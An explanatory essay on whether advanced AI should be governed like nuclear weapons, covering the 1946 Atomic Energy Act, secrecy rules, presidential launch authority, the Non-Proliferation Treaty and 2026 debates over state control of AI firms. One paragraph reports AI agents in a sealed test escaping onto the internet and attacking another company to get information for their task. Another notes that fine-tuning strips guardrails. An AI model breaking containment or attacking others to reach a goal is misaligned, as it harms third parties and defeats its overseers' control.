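# Should advanced AI be governed like nuclear weapons or developed commercially?

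## The question and the background it needs

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy still disagree about whether governments should control advanced AI as they control nuclear weapons or let companies develop and sell it. The US government started the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bomb, and ran it in secret. It kept the weapons for itself afterwards, and Congress wrote this into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. By contrast, companies build the most advanced AI systems and offer them to the public, and more than a billion people now use AI. An essay in Mint calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" for this reason. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported a discussion in which experts listed the same difference first. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable machine-learning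 models in 2023, while governments built two.

### What the companies build

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term is relative, so a model can stop qualifying within months as stronger ones are released. In late 2026, the strongest models open to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

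A developer trains such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Those numbers, called weights, are the finished product and are stored in a set of computer files. Anyone with the files and enough computers can run the model, without the engineers, data or money that went into making it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) observes that models spread cheaply once the weights are out. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, needs fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that only large industrial plants produce.

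Creating a model's weights is expensive, mainly because of compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of an international scientific assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many. Developers finish sooner by linking very large numbers of specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero consider this dependence on a scarce physical input a real similarity to nuclear technology, and they put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds.

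AI is less like nuclear weapons in what it can be used for. Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy can use it; Makrehchi's examples are steam engines, electricity and computing. One frontier model can write software, summarise a contract and help a chemist look for a drug. Klyman and Piliero point out that the same system might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and that no separate "mode" divides the peaceful abilities from the harmful ones. Nuclear technology has a rough dividing line, because a power station can run without either of the processes that yield bomb-grade material. A government can therefore lock up warheads without taking a useful product away from anyone, but locking up a frontier model would also prevent people from using it for drug research and contract summaries.

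### Degrees of commercialisation

The word "commercial" covers several different arrangements. In the least commercial, a company owns its research and keeps the model in-house, where only its staff can use it. A step further is trusted access, in which the weights stay on the company's own computers and vetted organisations use the model over the internet. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, gives the example of Anthropic, which first shared its model Claude Mythos 5 on a limited basis so that trusted organisations could patch weaknesses in their software.

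General hosted access extends the same service to anyone with an account. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users within months of its launch in 2022, is a familiar example. The provider still runs every copy of the model, so it can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model.

With an open-weight release, the company gives up that control by publishing the weights, which anyone can then download, run privately and alter. The company can quickly end access to a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied. Klyman and Piliero note that users can remove a model's guardrails easily and cheaply by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on new data. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the same international assessment found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight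 models.

One developer may do several of these things at once, selling one model while holding back a stronger one and giving away an older one. The number of customers also doesn't determine how much harm a model can do. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, in a sealed computing environment with no customers involved. According to War on the Rocks, the agents found a way onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task.

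Who owns a technology, how much is disclosed about it and who may use it are separate choices. They can look like a single policy because governments made them together for the bomb, choosing to own the weapons, keep the knowledge secret and reserve the use for themselves. But both companies and states can withhold knowledge or share it. A company that never explains how it trained a model and keeps the weights in a guarded data centre can be more secretive than many government laboratories. European governments pay for CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and its scientists publish their results openly. Permitted use also varies under both kinds of ownership. The US government owns the GPS satellites and lets the whole world use the signal, while American power companies own nuclear reactors that they may run only under a government licence.

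A demand to treat AI like nuclear weapons could be about secrecy, public ownership or both. One person might want companies to guard their model weights as closely as a weapons laboratory guards its designs, but still want those companies to stay private and sell to everyone. Another might want a public AI laboratory that publishes everything.

### How the comparison arose

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, contrasted state laboratories with companies more than two decades before ChatGPT. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he observed that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century had come largely from military work in government laboratories. In his view, the next dangerous technologies were genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, which were being developed almost exclusively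 by companies. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

He thought the situation in 1945 was simpler than his own. People could separate the military and commercial uses of nuclear technology reasonably well, radioactivity revealed when a test had taken place, and a laboratory such as Los Alamos could keep its results secret for a time. The newer technologies had such market value that he found it hard to imagine anyone pursuing them only in national laboratories. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant deliberately abandoning the most dangerous lines of research. He expected the inspections this would require to conflict with companies' wish to protect proprietary information.

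Joy's point about ownership has held up better than his point about materials. He wrote that the new technologies would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare raw materials. But training a frontier model today requires a vast data centre full of scarce chips. Leaked or published weights come much closer to what he feared, because the expensive training is already done.

Some AI companies were among those who revived the nuclear comparison in 2023. That May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by three of the company's leaders, called for "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear programmes to check that no material goes to weapons. Its AI counterpart would inspect the most powerful systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could deploy a system. These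 powers would apply only above a threshold of capability or computing resources. Companies and open-source projects could develop systems below that threshold without licences or audits.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea within weeks, as Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) reported. That July the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In his speech there, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres named the atomic agency as one possible model, along with the UN's civil aviation organisation and its climate panel. He acknowledged that powerful AI models were already available to the public, that AI tools could cross borders and leave very little trace, and that the leading role of private firms had few parallels in other strategic technologies.

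These proposals mainly borrowed inspection from nuclear governance. OpenAI also mentioned a joint project under major governments, which existing efforts might join, but only as one possible way to coordinate. An inspectorate modeled on the IAEA would not own or command any AI systems, and companies would continue to build and sell them, subject to its inspections.

By 2025, the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons had its own research literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw on the nuclear record to advise on AI. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, a preprint server and the open web, then followed up the reference lists of the works that qualified. The review excludes works that mention the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that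 make no recommendations, and arguments for extending existing treaties to cover particular AI weapons.

Hatz sorts them by the problem they address:

- **Early development.** These studies look at the first years of nuclear technology, especially the time between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when scientists could see the weapon coming and some tried to prevent or control it.
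- **International security and strategy.** Here writers borrow ideas such as deterrence. One proposal would have rival powers hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure.
- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the favourite model, and also the most criticised.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This newer group studies bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civil reactors, and asks whether AI developers should likewise have to show in advance that risks stay below a set level.

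Many critics reject the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons because the two technologies differ so much. Hatz's main finding is that most uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity. Nuclear strategy supplies a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states, including how AI rivalry differs. Nuclear history also supplies warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to place atomic energy under international control, and one of the reviewed studies concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Researchers can also learn about AI from the places where the analogy fails, for example by finding that inspectors cannot track software as they track uranium. Finally, the history widens the range of options that people are willing to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing the most dangerous nuclear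 activities to an international body.

This is a persuasive defence of the comparison as an aid to thought, though the sample favours that conclusion. Hatz selected works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and make recommendations, so the 43 probably include few by writers who considered the analogy and abandoned it. The finding also provides little evidence about whether any particular nuclear control would work on AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the framing is harmful because it inflates expectations and draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors.

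In 2026 several writers took up ownership and command within a single country, which are not among Hatz's four headings. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, the foreign-policy analyst Ivo Daalder asks why companies may own a technology that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, has compared to nuclear material. Daalder wants governments to own it and suggests, half expecting ridicule, that the European Union buy Anthropic. War on the Rocks looks at command. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide almost alone to release a model that might later contribute to large-scale harm. But the president is chosen by voters and can be impeached by Congress, whereas a chief executive answers to investors. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion, LaRoche and Panda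 (2026) hold that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

### Four decisions

Arguments about ownership and command concern governing authority, the power to make the final decision about a system. For AI, that power covers four decisions, and different bodies can make them.

Building a new AI model takes chips, money and months of work, and company executives currently decide whether to do it. In a 2023 post, OpenAI considered moving part of that decision away from them through a collective limit on the yearly growth of frontier AI capability.

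The decision to release an AI system has almost no counterpart in nuclear weapons, which governments do not make available to the public. It includes how widely to release the system, across the range described above, from a few vetted organisations to anyone with an internet connection. Chief executives are the most visible decision-makers, although the US government intervened in some releases during 2026.

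Using a nuclear weapon is a single momentous act, and in the United States it takes one person's order. Users of a general-purpose model decide what to do with it many millions of times a day, within the provider's rules, so no official could approve each use. Authority over use therefore has to mean the power to set those rules, decide who may have an account, and cut people off. OpenAI wanted the public to set wide bounds democratically and individual users to keep a good deal of control within them.

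The last decision is whether to halt a training run, switch off a model already in service or abandon a line of research. As long as the weights stay on a provider's computers, the provider can stop the model, and so can any government able to give the provider orders. Once thousands of strangers have copies, no company or government can be sure of stopping the model, even with the legal power to do so.

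## How nuclear weapons technology is governed

The US government makes all four of those decisions for nuclear weapons. No American company may build a bomb for itself, sell one, use one or decide when to retire one. The government's authority depends on several controls that Congress, presidents and diplomats created at different times and for different reasons.

| Control | What it forbids | Who enforces it | What it rests on |
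|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Private possession of nuclear weapons, or of plants that could make enough material for one | The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors, with the FBI and federal prosecutors | Statute |
| Classification | Passing secret nuclear information to people without clearance | The same bodies | A definition written into statute |
| Control of fissile material | Holding, moving, importing or exporting the material without permission | The same bodies | Statute, and the difficulty of making the material |
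| Command over use | Any use that the president has not authorised | The president and the military chain of command | Presidential directives, possession of the weapons and coded locks |
| Limits on spread | Giving other states weapons or help in making them; for most states, building them at all | National governments, with international inspectors | Export law at home and a 1968 treaty abroad |

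The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* established state ownership, classification, and control of fissile material. Command over the use of nuclear weapons developed alongside it, mostly through presidential orders. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 to let companies into nuclear power, and later broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work now belongs to the Department of Energy. The 1946 text is still the best place to study the controls because it contains their strictest form.

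### How the Army lost control

The Army ran the Manhattan Project and expected to shape whatever replaced it. According to the historian Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, military lawyers drafted the May-Johnson bill in the last weeks of the war with help from two leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The bill would have allowed serving officers to sit on a part-time governing board and hold its two full-time administrative posts, as the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) records.

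President Harry Truman backed the bill in October 1945. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories complained about it. The four main project sites agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week, according to the American Physical Society. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November.

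Many scientists objected to military control because they associated the Army with arbitrary decisions and a bureaucracy that did not understand their work. Other critics doubted that an authoritarian institution would answer to the public. According to the Department of Defense history, supporters of civilian control also expected it to win more cooperation from scientists and make a better impression abroad. They also argued on constitutional grounds that a force this powerful belonged with civilians directly responsible to the president.

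In December, Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill to put atomic energy under a full-time civilian commission. Atomic Archive notes that Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. But McMahon's bill also gave the state a monopoly over most of the technology, so the dispute was about which part of the government would control atomic energy, and hardly about private ownership. Truman signed an amended version on 1 August 1946, and the new Commission took over from the Army in 1947.

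### What Congress put in public hands

The president appointed the Commission's five members with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not hold other jobs. The Commission had to inform and consult a liaison committee of military representatives on military matters. If the committee objected to something the Commission did, the secretary of war or of the navy could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final. The Commission also had to keep a joint committee of eighteen members of Congress informed.

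Congress made all existing and future fissile material in the country the Commission's property. This included even material that a private laboratory lawfully made in its own research, though the laboratory would receive compensation. A university or hospital could hold some with permission, but could not own it or receive enough for a weapon. Miners could still own uranium ore, but once it had left the ground they needed a licence to transfer or export any significant quantity.

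The Commission also owned every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, although it could hire contractors to run them. Smaller research facilities could remain privately owned. No "person", a term that included companies, universities and foreign governments, could make, transfer or acquire a nuclear weapon without the Commission's authority. The Commission itself needed the president's express consent to produce bombs, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

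Peaceful uses also needed permission. Before the Commission could license a new industrial use of atomic energy, it had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. It then had to wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days, which gave legislators time to intervene. Congress also told the Commission to refuse or restrict licences that might help create a monopoly.

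A patent publishes an invention and lets its owner stop others from using it, so Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. It revoked existing ones and paid their owners. Anyone who made such an invention had to send the Commission a complete description within sixty days, unless a patent application already contained one, and could then ask for an award. Peaceful inventions could still be patented, but the Commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest". The Commission's licensees could then use the invention, and the owner could collect a reasonable royalty but not refuse.

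A person who wilfully broke the rules on plants, material or weapons faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The maximum rose to twenty years if the offender meant to help a foreign nation. If the offender meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death.

### Restricted Data and the scientists' bargain

The scientists who defeated the Army's bill had wanted open research as well as civilian control. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* says that McMahon's first draft left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, though Wellerstein recalls the draft as having no secrecy provisions. Legislators then struggled to draw a line between basic and technical information, and worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave too little protection.

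In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press the story of Igor Gouzenko, whose disclosures had exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein writes that the leak wrecked the campaign against secrecy, though the ring itself did not much worry Groves, who had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. In April McMahon's committee added a strict secrecy clause to its bill. The House then added FBI investigations of everyone with access and raised the maximum penalty to death.

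The scientists put up little resistance. In Wellerstein's account, their movement had lost momentum, and they mainly wanted Congress to pass a bill that did not put the military in charge. The final Act made almost a whole field of knowledge secret by default, which was stricter than the Army's bill they had fought. Under that bill, the new commission would have issued guidelines about what to keep secret, much as the Army and Navy did with their own documents.

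The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled nuclear information through a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Commission could release an item if it found that publication would not harm the country's defence and security. It could not add anything to the category, because all data that met the definition was already included. Wellerstein explains this odd design as an attempt to let the Commission enforce secrecy while Congress set its scope. He considers the reasoning behind it very poor.

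Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas other official secrets are protected only after an official decides they need to be. Quist therefore calls Restricted Data "born classified", and others say "born secret". The rule applies even if the government neither produced the information nor paid for it. Quist points out that a private person could originate Restricted Data and then lose the right to possess it for lack of a security clearance.

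The Act's criminal penalties were narrower than its definition of Restricted Data. To convict someone for disclosing such data, prosecutors had to show that the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the data would be used to do either. The maximum sentence for someone who had only "reason to believe" was ten years, and no prosecution could begin without the attorney general's express direction. But the Commission could also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance, and the Act set no test of intent for such orders.

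### Command over use

The authority to order a nuclear attack developed separately from these provisions, starting after the United States dropped the first two bombs.

Groves drafted the order for the atomic attacks on Japan, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, approved it on 25 July 1945. The order named four possible target cities and let the commander in the Pacific choose the day according to the weather. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* that it also told him to use further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman had gone along with the plans but signed nothing. Groves later described the president's role as "one of noninterference" (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*).

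On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves told General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, that a third bomb would be ready about a week later. Marshall wrote on the memo that the bomb was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because he found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. Japan's surrender offer, made early that morning, probably also influenced him. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, cautions that nobody knows exactly when Marshall saw the memo, but accepts the cabinet diary that records Truman's words.

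#### Custody

After the war, the president's control depended on custody, meaning physical possession of the bombs. The 1946 Act left them with the civilian Commission until the president directed it to deliver some to the armed forces. Until then, commanders had no bombs to use. As The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains, the custody rule therefore gave the president control over the bombs' use, although Congress had not legislated on that.

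The armed forces repeatedly asked for custody of the weapons. At a meeting in New Mexico in May 1948, Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that the bombs were complicated and needed constant inspection and testing by specialists. General Kenneth Nichols, speaking for the services, replied that a single military command had to have the bombs at hand in an emergency, and that troops could not rely on a weapon they had never handled, assembled or repaired. According to the Department of Defense history, the meeting's chair thought a compromise was possible in which the military kept the bombs and civilian specialists came in to examine them.

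In July 1948, however, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. Knight-Boyle notes that the bombs of 1948 had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. Days later Truman heard both sides and refused the transfer. He said that the bomb was not a military weapon, since it served to wipe out women, children and unarmed people.

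Even then, the government had no written policy on who could order an attack. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, had pointed out the gap that May and suggested that the country's most senior officers might act on their own initiative. In September, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, known as NSC-30, reserved the decision for the president, to make "when he considers such decision to be required", and gave him almost no criteria for making it. The council declined to settle in advance whether or when the country would use the bomb, partly because any sign of hesitation might encourage a Soviet attack.

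Civilian custody did not last. According to the Department of Energy, Truman ended the Commission's exclusive custody in April 1951, during the Korean War, by transferring complete bombs to the Air Force. He never let the military have more than nine. Under his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, new designs sealed the nuclear core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer store it separately, and planners wanted weapons ready at short notice. By January 1961, the armed forces held about 90 per cent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons, according to figures cited in The President and the Bomb.

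#### Delegation and locks

Eisenhower also authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. From 1956, air defence forces could use them against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. President Kennedy's national security adviser warned him in 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country had attacked. Later presidents withdrew these permissions, the last apparently in 1992, as Knight-Boyle recounts. Better warning and communications had made them less necessary.

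Kennedy also wanted a physical safeguard. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962) committed the government to fitting "permissive links" to all the American nuclear weapons it had dispersed to NATO commands. The typical device was an electro-mechanical lock that left the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought such a lock would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from unauthorised use in a crisis. It could not guarantee that a weapon was useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it, because that would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tampered with the lock.

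Wiesner also observed that officers at any level of command could hold the number that opened the lock, down to the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer knew it, the lock added nothing to the president's control. A lock can enforce a decision about who holds authority, but people still have to make that decision and follow it. The Navy's missile submarines had no equivalent device until 1997.

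#### Sole authority today

The US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, though officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. If enemy missiles were on their way, he might have less than ten minutes to decide. To order an attack, he contacts a military command centre, proves his identity with a code from a card, and chooses a prepared option or asks for a new one. The centre turns his order into a short encrypted message, which includes the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews check the message against codes in their own safes and then launch. A squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five two-person crews, but two crews can launch all fifty even if the other three refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space that support the president's authority.

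Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself to prevent their use, whereas the main argument for sole presidential authority now is speed. The legal basis for that authority is less firm than its long history suggests. In November 1950 the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise use of the bomb, but *The President and the Bomb* finds no such statute, only guidance and directives. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) instead treats the power as inherent in the president's constitutional role as Commander in Chief. That role explains why no general can overrule the president, but not why nuclear weapons need the president's personal order when most other weapons do not. That requirement comes from choices Truman and his successors made.

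### The bargain of 1968

In 1946 the only limits on the spread of nuclear weapons technology were American. Congress banned the export of fissile material and barred Americans from helping to produce it abroad. It also stopped the country from exchanging information with others on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Even Britain, a wartime partner in the bomb project, lost its access. But an American law could not prevent a foreign government with its own physicists and uranium from building a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and Britain, France and China had done so by the end of 1964.

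The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, divides its members into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

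The states without nuclear weapons received two things in return. The treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to sharing equipment, materials and knowledge for that purpose. All members, including the five with weapons, also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. This duty is much less precise than those of the states without weapons. It has no deadline, and inspectors cannot verify good faith as they can check whether a state has diverted plutonium. A state may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

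### If a private firm invented a bomb

Congress did not have private inventors in mind when it drafted the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Wellerstein observes that atomic energy was already in effect a nationalised industry, and the Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly over most of it. But companies build frontier AI, so the case Congress overlooked is the one most relevant to AI. An example would be an American firm that worked out a complete nuclear weapon design with its own money and no government secrets while the Act was in force.

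The firm could legally have designed the weapon, because Congress expressly left weapons research outside the ban, but building it would have been a crime, whoever had invented it. State ownership would therefore have fully bound the firm only once it moved from design to manufacture.

Control of fissile material would have restricted the firm most. Without enough plutonium or enriched uranium, it could not have built a bomb even from a perfect design. The firm could not have bought that much material or owned a plant capable of making it, and any material it did produce would have belonged to the Commission. This control also depends less on the firm's obedience than the others do, since an enrichment plant is large, expensive and hard to hide.

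Classification would have applied from the first successful calculation. The firm would have had to report its invention within sixty days and could not have patented it or shared it with anyone who lacked clearance. The government's ability to enforce these rules against an unwilling firm is much less certain. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and they complied. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine, refused to withdraw an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government obtained a preliminary injunction but dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Quist says this is the only time the government has taken a noncompliant private party to court over Restricted Data. No final ruling settled whether born secrecy can bind people who never had access to official secrets, and Wellerstein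 thinks the rule is probably unconstitutional.

American law would have barred an American company that invented nuclear weapons from exporting a weapon or fissile material. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty places its duties on governments. If the inventor were a company in a treaty country without nuclear weapons, that country's government would have to stop the company under its own laws. The treaty would not require this of a government that had not joined it.

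The rules on who commands the use of nuclear weapons would not have bound the firm. NSC-30 and the directives that followed it set out whose orders the armed forces must obey, and a company is outside that chain of command. The code locks are fitted to the government's own weapons. Ordinary criminal law would still have forbidden the firm to set off its bomb, but the president would have gained command of the weapon only after the government took possession of it.

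## The argument that equal danger calls for equal control

An American company that invented a nuclear weapon could not lawfully have built it. Several writers want governments to treat the developers of advanced AI in a similar way, because they believe the danger is as great. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI can do harm on the scale of nuclear weapons, or soon will be able to.
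2. Society may not leave decisions that risk such harm to private parties.
3. State control would lower the risk.
4. Therefore the state should control advanced AI.

Daalder made this case in August 2026. For the scale of the danger, he relies largely on people who work on AI, including Amodei and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had just won the Fields Medal and was leaving his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He objects that governments inspect and license civil nuclear work, keep new drugs off the market until they have passed years of trials, and forbid companies to own nuclear weapons, yet leave AI almost entirely unregulated. He distrusts private decisions about AI because each developer fears that if it holds back, a less careful rival will take the lead. He would therefore like Anthropic's owners to sell the company and its intellectual property to the European Union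 instead of listing it on the stock market.

His examples support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Private companies make medicines and run nuclear power stations, but they need the state's approval to sell the medicines or start the reactors. Of the technologies he lists, only the weapons are closed to private owners. "Control" could mean a licence or a transfer of ownership, and his premises do not show which is needed. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also wants state ownership, but partly because he does not trust the small group of rich men who control AI.

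### What a state will tolerate

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, reached a similar-sounding conclusion with a different argument in March 2026, when the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on military use of its models. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* starts from the claim that laws depend on someone's ability to enforce them. Some capabilities are powerful enough to change what even the United States can do. The United States can bomb Iran, for example, but nuclear weapons make North Korea a much harder target. If AI becomes that powerful, Thompson argues, a company that builds it and insists on the final say over its use is creating a power base that might rival the American military. He thinks the government would not tolerate this, and would destroy the company or remove Amodei unless Anthropic accepted a subordinate position. He acknowledged that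 current models were nowhere near that powerful.

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith bases his argument on the state's monopoly on force. A government that a private militia can defeat cannot make laws or defend the country. Americans may therefore own guns, but not a tank with a working main gun, and certainly not a nuclear bomb. Someone with one bomb could not defeat the whole army, but the army could not stop them from destroying a city. Smith applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He says a chief executive with sole control of such a system would in effect be emperor of the Earth, and several such executives would be warlords. He expects any nation-state, democratic or not, to try to seize frontier AI in some way once it seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

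Both men are predicting what governments will do, not what they should do. Smith's prediction covers dictatorships as well as democracies, so if it justified seizing AI, it would justify a dictator in seizing it too. The prediction also depends on how much power AI gives its owner, whereas Daalder's argument depends on how dangerous AI is. A perfectly safe model would still alarm a government if it gave its owner military superiority, and a model that helped strangers make a virus might kill millions without making its developer a rival to the state.

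Thompson accepts the distinction. In an interview on the talk show TBPN, he said that his piece was "not a normative article" and that by "intolerable" he meant intolerable to those with power. He does prefer to trust an elected president and Congress over a company executive. But in the same essay he favours open-weight models, which is close to the opposite of nuclear-style restriction, because he expects AI to be the best defence against AI. Smith goes beyond prediction and advises AI companies to submit to the state.

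Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on global problems, replied that Thompson may be right about how powerful actors behave but moves from describing that behaviour to telling people to accept it. Wiblin also doubted that fear of a rival power explained the Pentagon's actions. A government that believed companies were building private nuclear weapons would presumably deal with the whole industry, propose legislation, try to stop the designs from leaking to China and keep AI researchers on its side. Instead, in March 2026 the government was punishing one company over contract terms while accepting another supplier. Thompson wanted Anthropic to leave decisions to Congress and the president, but the blogger Gruber (2026) pointed out that Congress had been absent from the whole affair.

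In June the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company shut them off for everyone. Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the conflict did not surprise him, because if these models were not powerful enough to justify drastic action, a later one would be. The order fits his prediction but is weak evidence for his explanation, since a government worried only about misuse by outsiders could have issued it too. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a way to bypass one model's safeguards.

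### A company that owns the bomb

Thompson asks what the United States would do if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military. Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the venture-capital firm a16z, turns the question into a story set in mid-1945. President Truman is facing an invasion of Japan that may cause millions of casualties when Robert Oppenheimer calls him. In this version, Oppenheimer runs a private company that sells fast food and weapons, and it has two atomic bombs in stock.

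Truman wants to buy both, but the company's board is uncomfortable with bombing cities. It offers a demonstration over an uninhabited area, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it when it detects a population centre. The company keeps its own bombs, and can turn that switch off. Torenberg admits that the right answer is not obvious, but he thinks anyone who objects to the government's demands must explain why somebody else deserves the power. DT Next's opinion column *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World’s Weirdest Men?* (2026) describes a Cold War version in which the chief executives of Lockheed, Boeing and two other arms makers control the whole American arsenal.

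The story makes a fair point about command, since few people would accept a private veto over a country's nuclear weapons, however sensible the first owner's conditions. Nobody elected that owner, and the next one may be worse. The story also reflects how AI companies can keep a less restricted model for themselves while selling a more restricted one.

But anyone who argues from this story assumes what they have to prove. Oppenheimer's bomb exists, works and can destroy a city, so the danger is not in doubt. His company is also the only supplier, whereas the Pentagon could end its contract with Anthropic and buy from a competitor, and had already reached an agreement with OpenAI. And Truman can only choose between holding the bomb himself and leaving it with the company. The story leaves out the possibility of a law passed by Congress, a licence, or a rule that neither of them may use the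 weapon on a city.

Unlike AI, the bomb also has only one use and one customer. The technology writer M.G. Siegler asks what the positive use of a nuclear bomb would be, and points out that even the people who fear AI most don't deny that it has good uses. Torenberg's story leaves out AI's customers other than the government. Thompson himself told TBPN that frontier AI costs so much to develop that companies can pay for it only by selling to everyone, which makes the government one fairly small customer.

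### What Amodei has said

Daalder, Thompson, Smith and Torenberg all use Amodei's comparisons against him or his company. One is his January 2026 remark that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He made a fuller but more limited comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June.

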